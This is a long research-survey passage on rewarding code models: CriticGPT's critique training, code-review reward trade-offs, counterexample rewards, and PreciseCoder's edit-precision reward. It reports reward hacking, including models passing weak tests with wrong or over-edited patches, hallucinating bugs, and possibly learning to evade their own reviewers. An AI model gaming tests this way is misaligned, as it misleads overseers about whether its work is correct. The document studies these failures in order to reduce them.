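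But the models didn't learn to exploit the gap. The share of such answers didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the same wrong outputs appeared before any training. On new tasks, the first model scored only 0.2 points higher after training on the larger set. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in the APPS experiment, and the tasks were easier. It may matter more that Zhang used the tests that came with the tasks, while Wen and colleagues deliberately picked the two that caught the fewest mistakes.

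Two studies of agents that repair real software disagree about how much stronger tests help. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that about a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Adding new tests that caught a quarter of these wrong patches lowered the training reward by 13 points. But applying the same tests to patches from a model trained without them lowered its reward by about as much, so the new tests seem to have changed the scores more than the model's behaviour. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained a model on identical tasks with either the original tests or strengthened ones. By step 250, the model had mastered 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests and 29.0% with the strengthened ones, but what it learned from the strengthened tests transferred better. Weak tests inflate the reward, but how much they damage the policy varies.

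The correlation of 0.59 between the reward and human evaluators is probably the most useful number in the APPS experiment for anyone designing a reward. It was nearly as high as the agreement between evaluators, yet training against the reward produced almost no gain in correctness. A reward can agree closely with people because it misses the same errors they do. Developers therefore also need to compare the reward with actual correctness, both before and after training.

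That comparison needs a different kind of check from the one used in the reward. The roughly 32 remaining tests for each APPS problem could show that the programs hadn't improved. The students mostly couldn't tell, even with ten minutes and money at stake, because they tried the same sort of simple input that the policy had already learned to handle. Written critiques might help evaluators look beyond such inputs. A developer who tries a newly trained model on a few easy examples is in the same position, and is likely to conclude that the training worked.

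## Rewarding critiques that find bugs: CriticGPT

The students who judged the APPS programs kept trying simple inputs. A list of suspected bugs beside each program might have shown them where else to look, and OpenAI had already trained a model to write such lists. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes this model, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that takes a programming question and an answer, quotes suspicious passages from the answer and comments on each one. OpenAI trained it with ordinary RLHF, which required a reward model that scores critiques of code rather than the code itself.

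### Planting a known bug

Critiques of unfamiliar code are hard to rate. A critique may contain an obscure claim that takes an hour to check, or leave out a serious bug that the rater hasn't noticed either. Many answers also have no serious bug, so a model learns little from critiques of them.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, a step they call tampering. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. In the paper's example, the original code uses `[[] for _ in range(n)]` to make n empty lists, and the contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`. The result looks the same when printed, but it is one list repeated n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

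Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from language models and one based on the contractor's description of the bug. The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and the critic was trained with PPO to score well on it. Dividing the paper's token totals by its average lengths gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, although the paper calls the tampered data the large majority.

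When a bug is known, much of the rating depends on whether a critique mentions a problem already described on the rater's screen. Contractors agreed significantly more often about this than about whether a critique was comprehensive, nitpicked or made something up. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the ChatGPT answer was poorly rated and had no bug description. Agreement was significantly higher for answers with an inserted, described bug. The paper plots these rates as bars without printing the values. The description may not explain the whole difference, because the inserted bugs were also more severe than natural ones, which could make the better critique more obvious.

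McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of the contractors. The researchers suspect that the raters' disagreements made the reward model worse.

### Four ratings that conflict

Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, which the paper groups into four attributes:

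- whether the critique was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem
- whether it included the known bug
- whether it contained a hallucinated bug or a nitpick (the form asked about these separately)
- how helpful it was overall, taking account of the rest and of style

A critique can easily do well on the first two by making many claims. A list of 20 suspected bugs probably includes the known one, along with several false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more hallucinations and nitpicks. They ask whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better than one that makes two minor complaints. The first is partly wrong but probably more useful.

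Only the overall ranking went into the reward model. Contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but no instructions on how many false alarms to accept for each real bug found. They used their own judgement to make that trade-off in each comparison.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made CriticGPT more cautious. It made far fewer spurious claims after this training but missed more bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which had also had more training. CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted.

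### Searching for a longer critique

To recover some of the missed bugs, McAleese and colleagues added a search that runs each time the critic is used. The software forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and forces each to quote another passage. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, from which it selects the one with the highest value of

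reward score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose a user asked for a function that returns the n highest scores in a list, and the assistant wrote this:

```python
def top_scores(scores, n):
    scores.sort()
    return scores[:n]
```

The function has two real faults. It sorts in ascending order, so it returns the lowest scores, and it reorders the caller's list. The table uses invented reward scores to show how the search would choose among three critiques.

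| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total, bonus 0 | Total, bonus 0.3 | Total, bonus 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Wrong order, changes caller's list | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | **2.4** | 3.0 |
| Both faults, a complaint about the function's name, and a claim that it crashes if n is too large | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | **3.4** |

With no bonus, the search picks the shortest critique, which misses the second bug. With a bonus of 0.3, it picks a critique that includes that bug. At 0.6, it picks the longest critique, which adds a nitpick and a false claim (Python actually returns the whole list if n is too large). The bonus is the same for true and false comments, so only the reward model can keep the false ones out. Roughly, the search adds a comment whenever the comment lowers the reward score by less than the bonus.

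McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus settings, which produced critiques with two to five highlights on average, and used the setting that averaged four highlights for most of their results. They don't know which setting would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have to collect separate training data with each setting and train an assistant on it, which they considered too expensive.

### How the critic compared with people

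The main comparison used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had already caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 62.8% of these comparisons, and to one from ordinary ChatGPT in 62.7%. The 69% interval for the first figure is 60.5% to 65.1%, and the usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

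The human critics reported a median of five years of Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code and look things up, but both ChatGPT and CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They acknowledge that some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were typical of the people whose labels trained ChatGPT.

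A larger model would also catch more bugs. The researchers extrapolated from a series of smaller models and estimated that ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, even if CriticGPT didn't use the search. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on.

In another experiment, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit, delete or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. On natural bugs, their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of unassisted people. They contained fewer hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than unassisted ones. Other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, which is no higher than the rate for CriticGPT's critiques alone.

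### What these results leave open

CriticGPT was meant to improve the labels used to train an assistant. McAleese and colleagues never trained an assistant on labels made with its help, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They also warn that critics may introduce consistent biases.

One experiment in the appendix tested the labels more directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick it without running code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution, and they suspect this imbalance explains the failure. Still, the problems were of the same kind as in the APPS experiment, and people needed the most help here.

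False critiques can also do harm. OpenAI acknowledges in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the paper, that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about a bug that doesn't exist. This makes another of the paper's results hard to interpret. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of answers rated flawless. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some of those reviewers may have believed a false report.

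The material was also narrow. At least half the lines of each ChatGPT response had to be Python, and the tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens. CriticGPT could not follow a bug across several files. It never had to judge an explanation either, because the researchers kept only the largest block of code from each response. CriticGPT would not have seen the paragraph about integer division in Reply C from the first section.

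Inserted bugs also differ from the mistakes that models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs instead of relying on contractors, and later researchers did this to train code-repair models. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) penalizes the bug-inserting model when the repairing model always succeeds or always fails. It also turns failed repairs into new training bugs, which resemble the mistakes a programmer makes halfway through a job. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) estimates a bug's difficulty from several repair attempts. The bug generator receives a reward of 1 if the success rate falls within a middle band and −1 if the bug is invalid, with a smaller penalty if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. OpenAI's contractors had checked difficulty more crudely, by making sure that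 a critic missed their bug at least once in three tries. Neither self-play project trained a critic, so it is still unclear whether bugs made this way would produce better critiques.

### A reviewer that programmers will keep using

By late 2025 OpenAI had trained a successor to review real changes to whole projects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how they built it into the company's Codex coding models. Trębacz had designed CriticGPT's search, but the new system strikes a different balance. The team deliberately gave up some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want the reviewer to make comments that maximize

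P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes of a programmer's time later, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth posting only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. Now suppose the comment only affects a training reward, so nobody has to check it, and a false alarm is as bad as losing 5 minutes. The threshold drops to about 8%.

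This is roughly why Trębacz and colleagues separate checking code during training from reviewing real code. In training, they use automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept that these will be over-sensitive. Such checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the programmer intended. The team warns that a model trained too hard against its checker may write overly cautious or stylised code, so false alarms are a problem in training too.

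The formula also needs a probability, but Bradley-Terry scores can only rank comments against each other. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) trained a reward model for code reviews on the sum of a pairwise ranking loss, like the one in the first section, and a loss for classifying each review as relevant or not. The classification loss gives the score an absolute meaning, although a relevant comment can still be wrong.

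Trębacz and colleagues eased the tradeoff between missed bugs and false alarms by giving GPT-5 access to the whole repository and letting it run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it had only the changed lines. Training it for code review improved it further, and people who rated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects found fewer of them incorrect or unimportant.

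At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to an edit, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The remaining comments are not necessarily false alarms, because an author may ignore a correct comment that isn't worth the trouble. An author may also act on a mistaken comment, especially since Codex often helped with the edits and shares its underlying model with the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own reviews, but say they have no clean way to measure this.

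OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a separate vulnerability tool that adds automated validation to spare security teams from sorting through false positives.

### Measured misses and false alarms

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that review agents produced a lot of noise when told to find every hidden issue. Their larger follow-up, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), measures missed bugs and noise separately. It uses 174 past changes to Python projects, each of which introduced a bug that the developers later fixed. A language model judges whether any of the reviewer's comments identifies that bug and what share of the comments are useful.

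The best systems found about a third of the bugs. When they could criticise and revise their own reviews, GPT-5-mini found 33.7% and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, but the share of comments that were useful was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A reviewer can get a result like this by making sensible suggestions about style while missing the important bugs, and a reward for useful comments alone would encourage that behaviour.

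The judges disagree too much for the other 22% of Gemini's comments to be read as its false-alarm rate. Three language models gave clearly different rates for the same comments. Three expert developers labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's reviews, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The finding that most known bugs go unnoticed is more reliable. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found a similar result, using tests to check whether a review leads to the improvement a human reviewer wanted. The agents it tested found about 40% of the issues.

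### Paying for bugs that a computer can confirm

A critic could also be required to prove its claim. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to inspect short Python functions, half of which had a bug inserted in one place. The model could either answer that the function was correct or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed. A computer can confirm the second answer by running the function on that input and comparing the result with that of a correct version. They gave a fixed reward for "correct" without checking it, a larger or smaller reward for a working counterexample, and no reward for one that failed.

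At the start of training, one model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time. If the reward is 1 for either answer, reporting a bug in a buggy program earns 0.735 on average, while calling the program correct always earns 1. GRPO will therefore tend to train the model to stop reporting bugs. If the reward for a working counterexample is 2, the average rises to 1.47, so reporting a bug earns more than calling the program correct. Bottman and Oblomkov found that when this average started above the fixed reward for calling a program correct, no run ended with a model that had stopped reporting bugs.

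Larger rewards for bug reports caused the opposite problem. When a bug report received three times the fixed reward on average, Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct. At twice the fixed reward, the models had done about as well on correct programs as before training. The drop is surprising because a bug report on a correct program is never rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute it to spillover, in which updates that make a model report bugs in faulty programs also make it report bugs in similar programs that are correct.

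Such a reviewer would be of little use on ordinary code. If one function in ten is buggy and the reviewer flags every buggy function and half of the correct ones, fewer than one report in five will be right. A failed counterexample at least exposes a false report before anyone acts on it. A model that repairs code directly may edit the program without that check, and Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found in *PreciseCoder* that training on unit tests alone teaches models to hallucinate bugs in correct code.

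*ExecCritic* (2026) applies the idea to whole repositories by training a model to write a test for a reported issue. The model gets no reward unless the test fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix. If the test meets that condition, the reward depends on its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct patches it accepts and the share of incorrect patches it rejects. This weights the rates of missed bugs and false alarms equally, whatever the mix of patches, so a test that rejects every patch scores only 50%.

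## Rewarding repairs: passing tests and leaving correct code alone

A model that repairs code may rewrite lines that already worked, and a unit-test reward does not discourage this as long as the program still passes. Zhan and colleagues studied what a debugging model learns from such a reward, then built PreciseCoder, a training method whose reward also depends on which lines needed to change.

### Repairs that rewrite working code

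Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026) created the debugging tasks for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, an earlier project by some of the same researchers. They took Python problems with known solutions, had language models change one line of a solution, and kept the change only if the program then failed its tests. Some tasks combine up to four of these bugs, spaced at least three lines apart.

The researchers planted the bugs, so they know which lines have to change and can measure each repair's edit precision and recall. Edit precision is the share of the changed lines that had to change, and a repair with low precision is over-edited. Recall is the share of the bugs that the repair fixed.

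Models with similar unit-test pass rates can differ a lot in edit precision. When instructed to make minimal edits, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 75.7%, but their edit precision was 39.7% and 71.8%. Without that instruction, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was below 20%. Newer models also differed in precision on a harder set of tasks with longer bugs, some of them in real projects. GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of those tasks with 60.9% precision, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% with 77.8% precision.

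Edit precision seems to match programmers' sense of how targeted a patch is. Annotators with more than five years of Python experience rated patches for this quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated with edit precision at 0.72. The researchers asked only about this quality, not whether the annotators would accept the patch.

### What a unit-test reward teaches

Zhan and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with GRPO and a reward of 1 for passing the tests. Once the pass rate began to level off, the average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. They also gave the model 200 correct programs to debug during training. It left 30.8% of them unchanged at the start and about 20.5% at the end.

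They conclude that the model learns from the reward to pass tests by editing more, but the evidence for longer edits is mixed. On 1,205 held-out tasks, the model changed slightly fewer lines after training than before (13.8 against 15.3). The same happened with a 9B model, and only a 27B model's edits grew, from 7.4 lines to 7.9.

Precision fell at all three model sizes, from 35.8% to 30.0% in the 4B model. Average edit length can fall at the same time if training removes a few very large rewrites, which dominate the average, but adds a few unneeded lines to many other repairs. The safer conclusion is that unit-test training increases the share of changed lines that are unnecessary, whether or not the edits get longer.

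The trained models also left fewer correct programs unchanged at every size, but they broke fewer of them. The 9B model left 30.7% unchanged, down from 36.6%, and broke 11.4%, down from 18.7%. Most of the extra edits therefore caused no test failures, though a reviewer would still have to read them.

### Checking the repair one fault at a time

PreciseCoder's reward depends on which parts of an edit helped fix the program. Suppose a program has two bugs. To check whether the model fixed the first, the software combines the model's edit for that bug with the reference repair for the second and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for the first bug even if it failed to fix the second. The software then looks for the smallest part of the model's edit that still fixes the bug.

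This gives two numbers:

recall = bugs fixed / bugs in the program

precision = necessary lines / all lines changed

The necessary lines are those in the smallest working part of each successful edit, up to the length of the reference repair plus a small tolerance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either is low. Zhan and colleagues set recall to 1 when the whole program passes its tests, because a complete rewrite may fix every bug but be impossible to match with the reference piece by piece.

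The full reward is

(2/3) × unit + (1/3) × F1

where unit is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Reply A passes the tests and changes only the one line of the `mean` function that had to change, so its reward is 1. Reply B also passes, but if no extra lines are allowed, only one of its eight edited lines counts as necessary. Its precision is 1/8, its F1 is 0.22 and its reward is 0.74. Reply C fixes nothing and gets 0. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* allows two extra lines per one-line bug, which could raise B's precision to 3/8 and its reward to 0.85, still below A's. The explanations in the replies do not affect the reward.

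Zhan and colleagues argue against the simpler method of subtracting a penalty for every changed line, because short edits are not much more likely to be correct. In samples from the untrained 4B and 9B models, passing the tests had a correlation of only 0.13 and 0.14 with shortness. Its correlation with F1 was above 0.62, partly because passing automatically sets recall to 1.

### Why the two terms need separate normalization

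GRPO's scaling of rewards within a group causes trouble when a reward has two parts. Suppose all six repairs in a group pass the tests and differ only in F1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of 1/3 and enlarges those differences, so a few unneeded lines in this group push the model as strongly as a failed test does in another.

Zhan and colleagues therefore standardise the test result and F1 separately within each group before adding them with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. For the three replies, this gives advantages of +0.93 for A, +0.33 for B and −1.26 for C, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. With tests alone, A and B each had +0.71.

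Separate normalization could rank a neat repair that fails above a clumsy one that passes. The researchers chose the weights to rule this out. In a group of six, the standardized test results of a passing and a failing repair differ by at least 2, while two standardized F1 scores differ by at most √12, or about 3.46. After weighting, these differences become at least 1.33 for the test results and at most 1.15 for F1, so the passing repair always scores higher. This holds for any F1 weight below 0.37.

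The second term also gives the model something to learn from when all the repairs get the same test score. When Zhan and colleagues scored recorded training groups with the tests alone, all six repairs got the same reward in 65% of the groups, so those groups gave no training signal. With the combined reward, that share fell to 39%, and in most of those groups the six repairs were identical.

### PreciseCoder against simpler methods

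The researchers trained on 5,274 tasks and tested on 1,205 held-out tasks from different programming problems. They also gave each model 1,512 correct programs to debug. EA-GRPO in the table is an existing method that penalizes long edits. PreciseCoder's 4B and 9B results are averages of three runs.

| Model | Passed tests (%) | Edit precision (%) | Lines changed | Correct code untouched (%) | Correct code broken (%) |
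|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | 36.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
| DPO | 51.5 | 40.5 | 8.7 | 30.6 | 17.7 |
| GRPO, tests only | 55.1 | 30.0 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| EA-GRPO | 53.3 | 58.6 | 3.7 | 43.3 | 18.8 |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3 | 64.9 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 13.5 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 41.2 | 43.9 | 13.7 | 36.6 | 18.7 |
| DPO | 56.6 | 52.1 | 7.3 | 41.3 | 13.4 |
| GRPO, tests only | 63.9 | 41.7 | 11.9 | 30.7 | 11.4 |
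| EA-GRPO | 59.3 | 67.0 | 3.5 | 47.0 | 13.5 |
| PreciseCoder | 62.5 | 67.7 | 3.0 | 51.6 | 11.8 |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 72.9 | 49.8 | 7.4 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
| GRPO, tests only | 76.3 | 43.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 |
| EA-GRPO | 77.3 | 77.0 | 2.7 | 44.4 | 16.6 |
| PreciseCoder | 79.3 | 79.2 | 2.6 | 45.8 | 11.1 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 86.1 | 61.5 | 4.1 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 82.0 | 53.5 | 5.2 | 31.0 | 13.4 |
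| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 76.1 | 57.8 | 4.8 | 39.7 | 21.5 |
| **Qwen3.8-Flash-Next** | 75.3 | 55.3 | 5.2 | 22.1 | 17.9 |

PreciseCoder cut the average edit to about three lines and passed roughly as many tasks as models trained only to pass tests. At 9B parameters it passed slightly fewer, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

EA-GRPO got most of the same improvement with a much simpler rule. When at least 80% of a group's repairs pass, it cuts each passing repair's reward by up to 5%, depending on how long the edit is compared with the other passing ones. Its precision at 9B is within a point of PreciseCoder's, but PreciseCoder broke fewer correct programs at every model size, which is its clearest advantage. Zhan and colleagues took EA-GRPO's settings from work on a different model, and tuning them for these models might have improved its results a little.

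DPO did less well than PreciseCoder, although its preference pairs contained much the same information. The researchers sampled 16 repairs per task from the starting model, ranked them by test results and F1, and paired high-ranked repairs with low-ranked ones. DPO raised precision by 5 points for the 4B model and 8 for the 9B model, compared with 29 and 24 for PreciseCoder. One likely reason is that DPO learned from a fixed set of repairs, while PreciseCoder kept scoring new ones.

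Another experiment shows that much of the improvement doesn't depend on penalizing extra lines. When the 4B model's reward combined the tests with recall alone, precision reached 52.2% and edits shrank to 3.8 lines. Recall doesn't directly penalize long edits, but rewriting the whole program makes it hard to match changes with individual bugs, so this reward probably still discouraged rewriting.

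GPT-5.6 Sol passed the most tasks, but its edit precision was well below that of the 27B PreciseCoder model. PreciseCoder had trained on thousands of tasks built in the same way as the test, so its higher precision doesn't show that it is a better debugger in general.

### Restraint when the prompt is wrong

The results on correct code need a caveat because Zhan and colleagues used the same prompt for correct and faulty programs. The prompt told the model to fix the bugs in code labelled "buggy", so to leave a correct program alone, the model had to disregard what the user had told it.

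They also tried prompting the model to check for bugs first and return the code unchanged if there were none. The table shows the share of correct programs the model left unchanged with each prompt.

| Size | Prompt | Starting model | GRPO, tests only | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | "Fix the bugs" | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 4B | "Check first" | 68.3% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| 9B | "Fix the bugs" | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
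| 9B | "Check first" | 71.0% | 51.5% | 73.7% |
| 27B | "Fix the bugs" | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |
| 27B | "Check first" | 75.5% | 67.9% | 80.4% |

With the neutral prompt, models trained on tests alone still leave far fewer correct programs untouched than the models they started from, with a gap of almost 20 points at 9B. But PreciseCoder's lead over the starting model shrinks from at least 14 points to between 3 and 5, so a developer who can control the prompt may gain more from rewording it than from changing the reward. Users often report a bug in the wrong place, though, and then the model has to doubt the report.

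Training on correct programs is another option. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 of them to the training tasks and rewarded the model for returning them unchanged, while still using only the unit-test reward for faulty programs. Even with the misleading prompt, the resulting 4B and 9B models left more than 70% of correct programs untouched and broke only 7.9%. They passed fewer tasks with real bugs (50.6% instead of 55.1% at 4B), but their repairs became more precise. The added precision supports the researchers' view that over-editing and hallucinated bugs are closely related problems.

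### What changed in the reasoning

Zhan and colleagues compared the reasoning that the models write before they answer. Both kinds of training made the 9B model reason for longer and quote more code. After PreciseCoder training, the model also used tentative phrases such as "might be" 10.8 times per 1,000 words, compared with 6.5 after training on tests alone, and it almost stopped arguing that a bug must exist because the prompt mentioned one.

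The PreciseCoder paper emphasises that its training taught the models to name the faulty lines. The share of tasks in which the 9B model quoted every buggy line rose from 43% to 71%. But training on tests alone raised it to 78%, so finding the right line can't be what separates precise repairs from over-edited ones at this size. The difference probably depends on what the model decides about the other lines.

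On correct programs, the 9B PreciseCoder model proposed 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words, compared with 4.7 for the starting model. It left 68% of programs unchanged in the quarter of cases where it proposed the most bugs, and 21% in the quarter where it proposed the fewest. Zhan and colleagues take this to mean that the model keeps testing possible bugs and rejecting them.

On 99% of the correct programs, the model kept reasoning until it hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. About half of its sentences were repeats, and it wrote "I found it" an average of 35 times per program. When it stopped before the limit, it left only 14% of programs unchanged. It may therefore leave some correct programs alone only because it runs out of tokens before it settles on a bug. The experiment doesn't show what it would do with a longer limit, and reasoning at this length takes a lot of compute.

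### Larger bugs and real projects

Training used only one-line bugs in single files, but the improvement carried over to the harder tasks with longer bugs and whole repositories. On these tasks, PreciseCoder raised precision by 17 to 20 points and the pass rate by 10 to 13 points over the starting models. For the 27B model, the average edit shrank from 18.4 lines to 6.8.

Zhan and colleagues also used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The 9B PreciseCoder model resolved 32.7% of them, compared with 25.9% for the starting model and 28.1% for the model trained on tests alone. Its successful patches changed 29% more lines than the developers' fixes, compared with 58% more for the model trained on tests alone. The gains were small at 27B, where PreciseCoder resolved 70.8% of the issues and the model trained on tests alone resolved 69.5%, a difference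 of six or seven issues.

In another run, the researchers applied the developers' fix before the agent started, leaving nothing to repair. The 27B PreciseCoder model broke 8.9% of these repositories, the starting model 11.0% and the tests-only model 13.1%.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some of the benchmark's tasks. A model that remembers the developers' fix will write a patch of about the right size without having learned to limit its edits. Memory may inflate all the scores above, but it can't easily explain the differences between them, because the comparisons are between versions of the same starting model.

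### Good repairs that change more code

Edit precision favors the shortest repair that passes the tests, but a good programmer sometimes has reason to do more. Reply A still divides by zero when the list is empty. Suppose another reply makes the same correction and adds a two-line check for empty lists. If no test uses an empty list, only one of its three changed lines counts as necessary. Its precision is 1/3 and its reward is 0.83, so training would push the model away from the safer function. The tolerance doesn't help, because it covers only lines needed to pass the tests.

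Zhu and colleagues inspected repairs that passed the tests with low precision. Only 1.9% had lost points for fixing real bugs that the reference solution didn't fix, while about two thirds had changed blocks of code that were already correct. Planted one-line bugs make this result likely, however, because everything outside the planted line came from a working solution. In a real project, the same mistake may occur in four files, or the right fix may be to replace a confusing function that keeps causing bugs.

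The method also needs a reference repair for every training task. Zhan and colleagues suggest using developers' patches, or a model's own patch if it passes the tests. If a model's patch contains needless lines, using it as the reference would loosen the standard for every later repair. The fault-by-fault checks add only 5 to 7% to training time.

Zhan and colleagues warn that a subtle mistake may be harder to spot in a short, tidy patch, and they recommend human review.

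### Which patches maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers are best placed to judge whether a repair is good. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing who or what had written it.

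Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. METR's category for poor code quality includes verbose code, but METR doesn't say how many patches the maintainers rejected for changing too much. The study shows that passing tests is not enough, but it doesn't show that more precise edits would close the gap. The models also had no chance to respond to the reviews, as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5,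 from 2025.

Security repairs show that a small patch can be a bad one. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. A third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped a crash failed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix. One such patch, for PHP, raises an error whenever the input looks unusual. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it rejects calls that PHP should handle. If the training tests were equally weak, a short patch like this could earn both a high F1 and the full reward for passing.

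Maintainers can also set the limits for each task themselves. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote the conditions a patch must meet. These can include tests, style checks by a language model, and limits on which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A patch that breaks an essential condition scores zero. Setting limits for each task allows a large edit where the maintainer thinks the job needs one, but each task took more than 40 hours to prepare, which would be very expensive for training data.

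Scores have risen since the benchmark's launch in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks. By October, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6, but on a revised version of the benchmark, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the conditions reflect maintainers' judgement.

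One published task asks for a new function that a project will use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same, but this violates the maintainer's conditions, because the warning would split in two if someone later sent the function's output elsewhere. The patch would pass tests today, and it might score higher on edit precision, since it probably changes fewer lines than the version the maintainer wanted.

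## Rewarding explanations of code and of fixes

PreciseCoder's reward depends only on the code. A hypothetical Reply D that made Reply A's one-line correction to the `mean` function but gave Reply C's false explanation about integer division would earn the same full reward as Reply A. The programmer would get a working function but a false idea of why the old one failed, and might then change other divisions that were correct.

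A reward that ranks Reply A above Reply D has to score the prose as well.

### A reward for resembling other explanations

In *LEDEX* (2024), Jiang, Li and colleagues trained models to explain why a program fails and then fix it, with a separate reward for each part. They collected wrong solutions to programming problems and had GPT-3.5-Turbo explain and repair each one. They kept a reply only if its repair passed all the tests, which left 13,735 explanations with their fixes. They fine-tuned three open models (StarCoder-15B, CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B) on these replies, then trained them further with PPO.

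The reward for a fix is

R(fix) = 5 × (C + U) − 5

where U is the share of unit tests that the fix passes and C is its average similarity to known correct fixes. Both run from 0 to 1, so the reward runs from −5 to 5.

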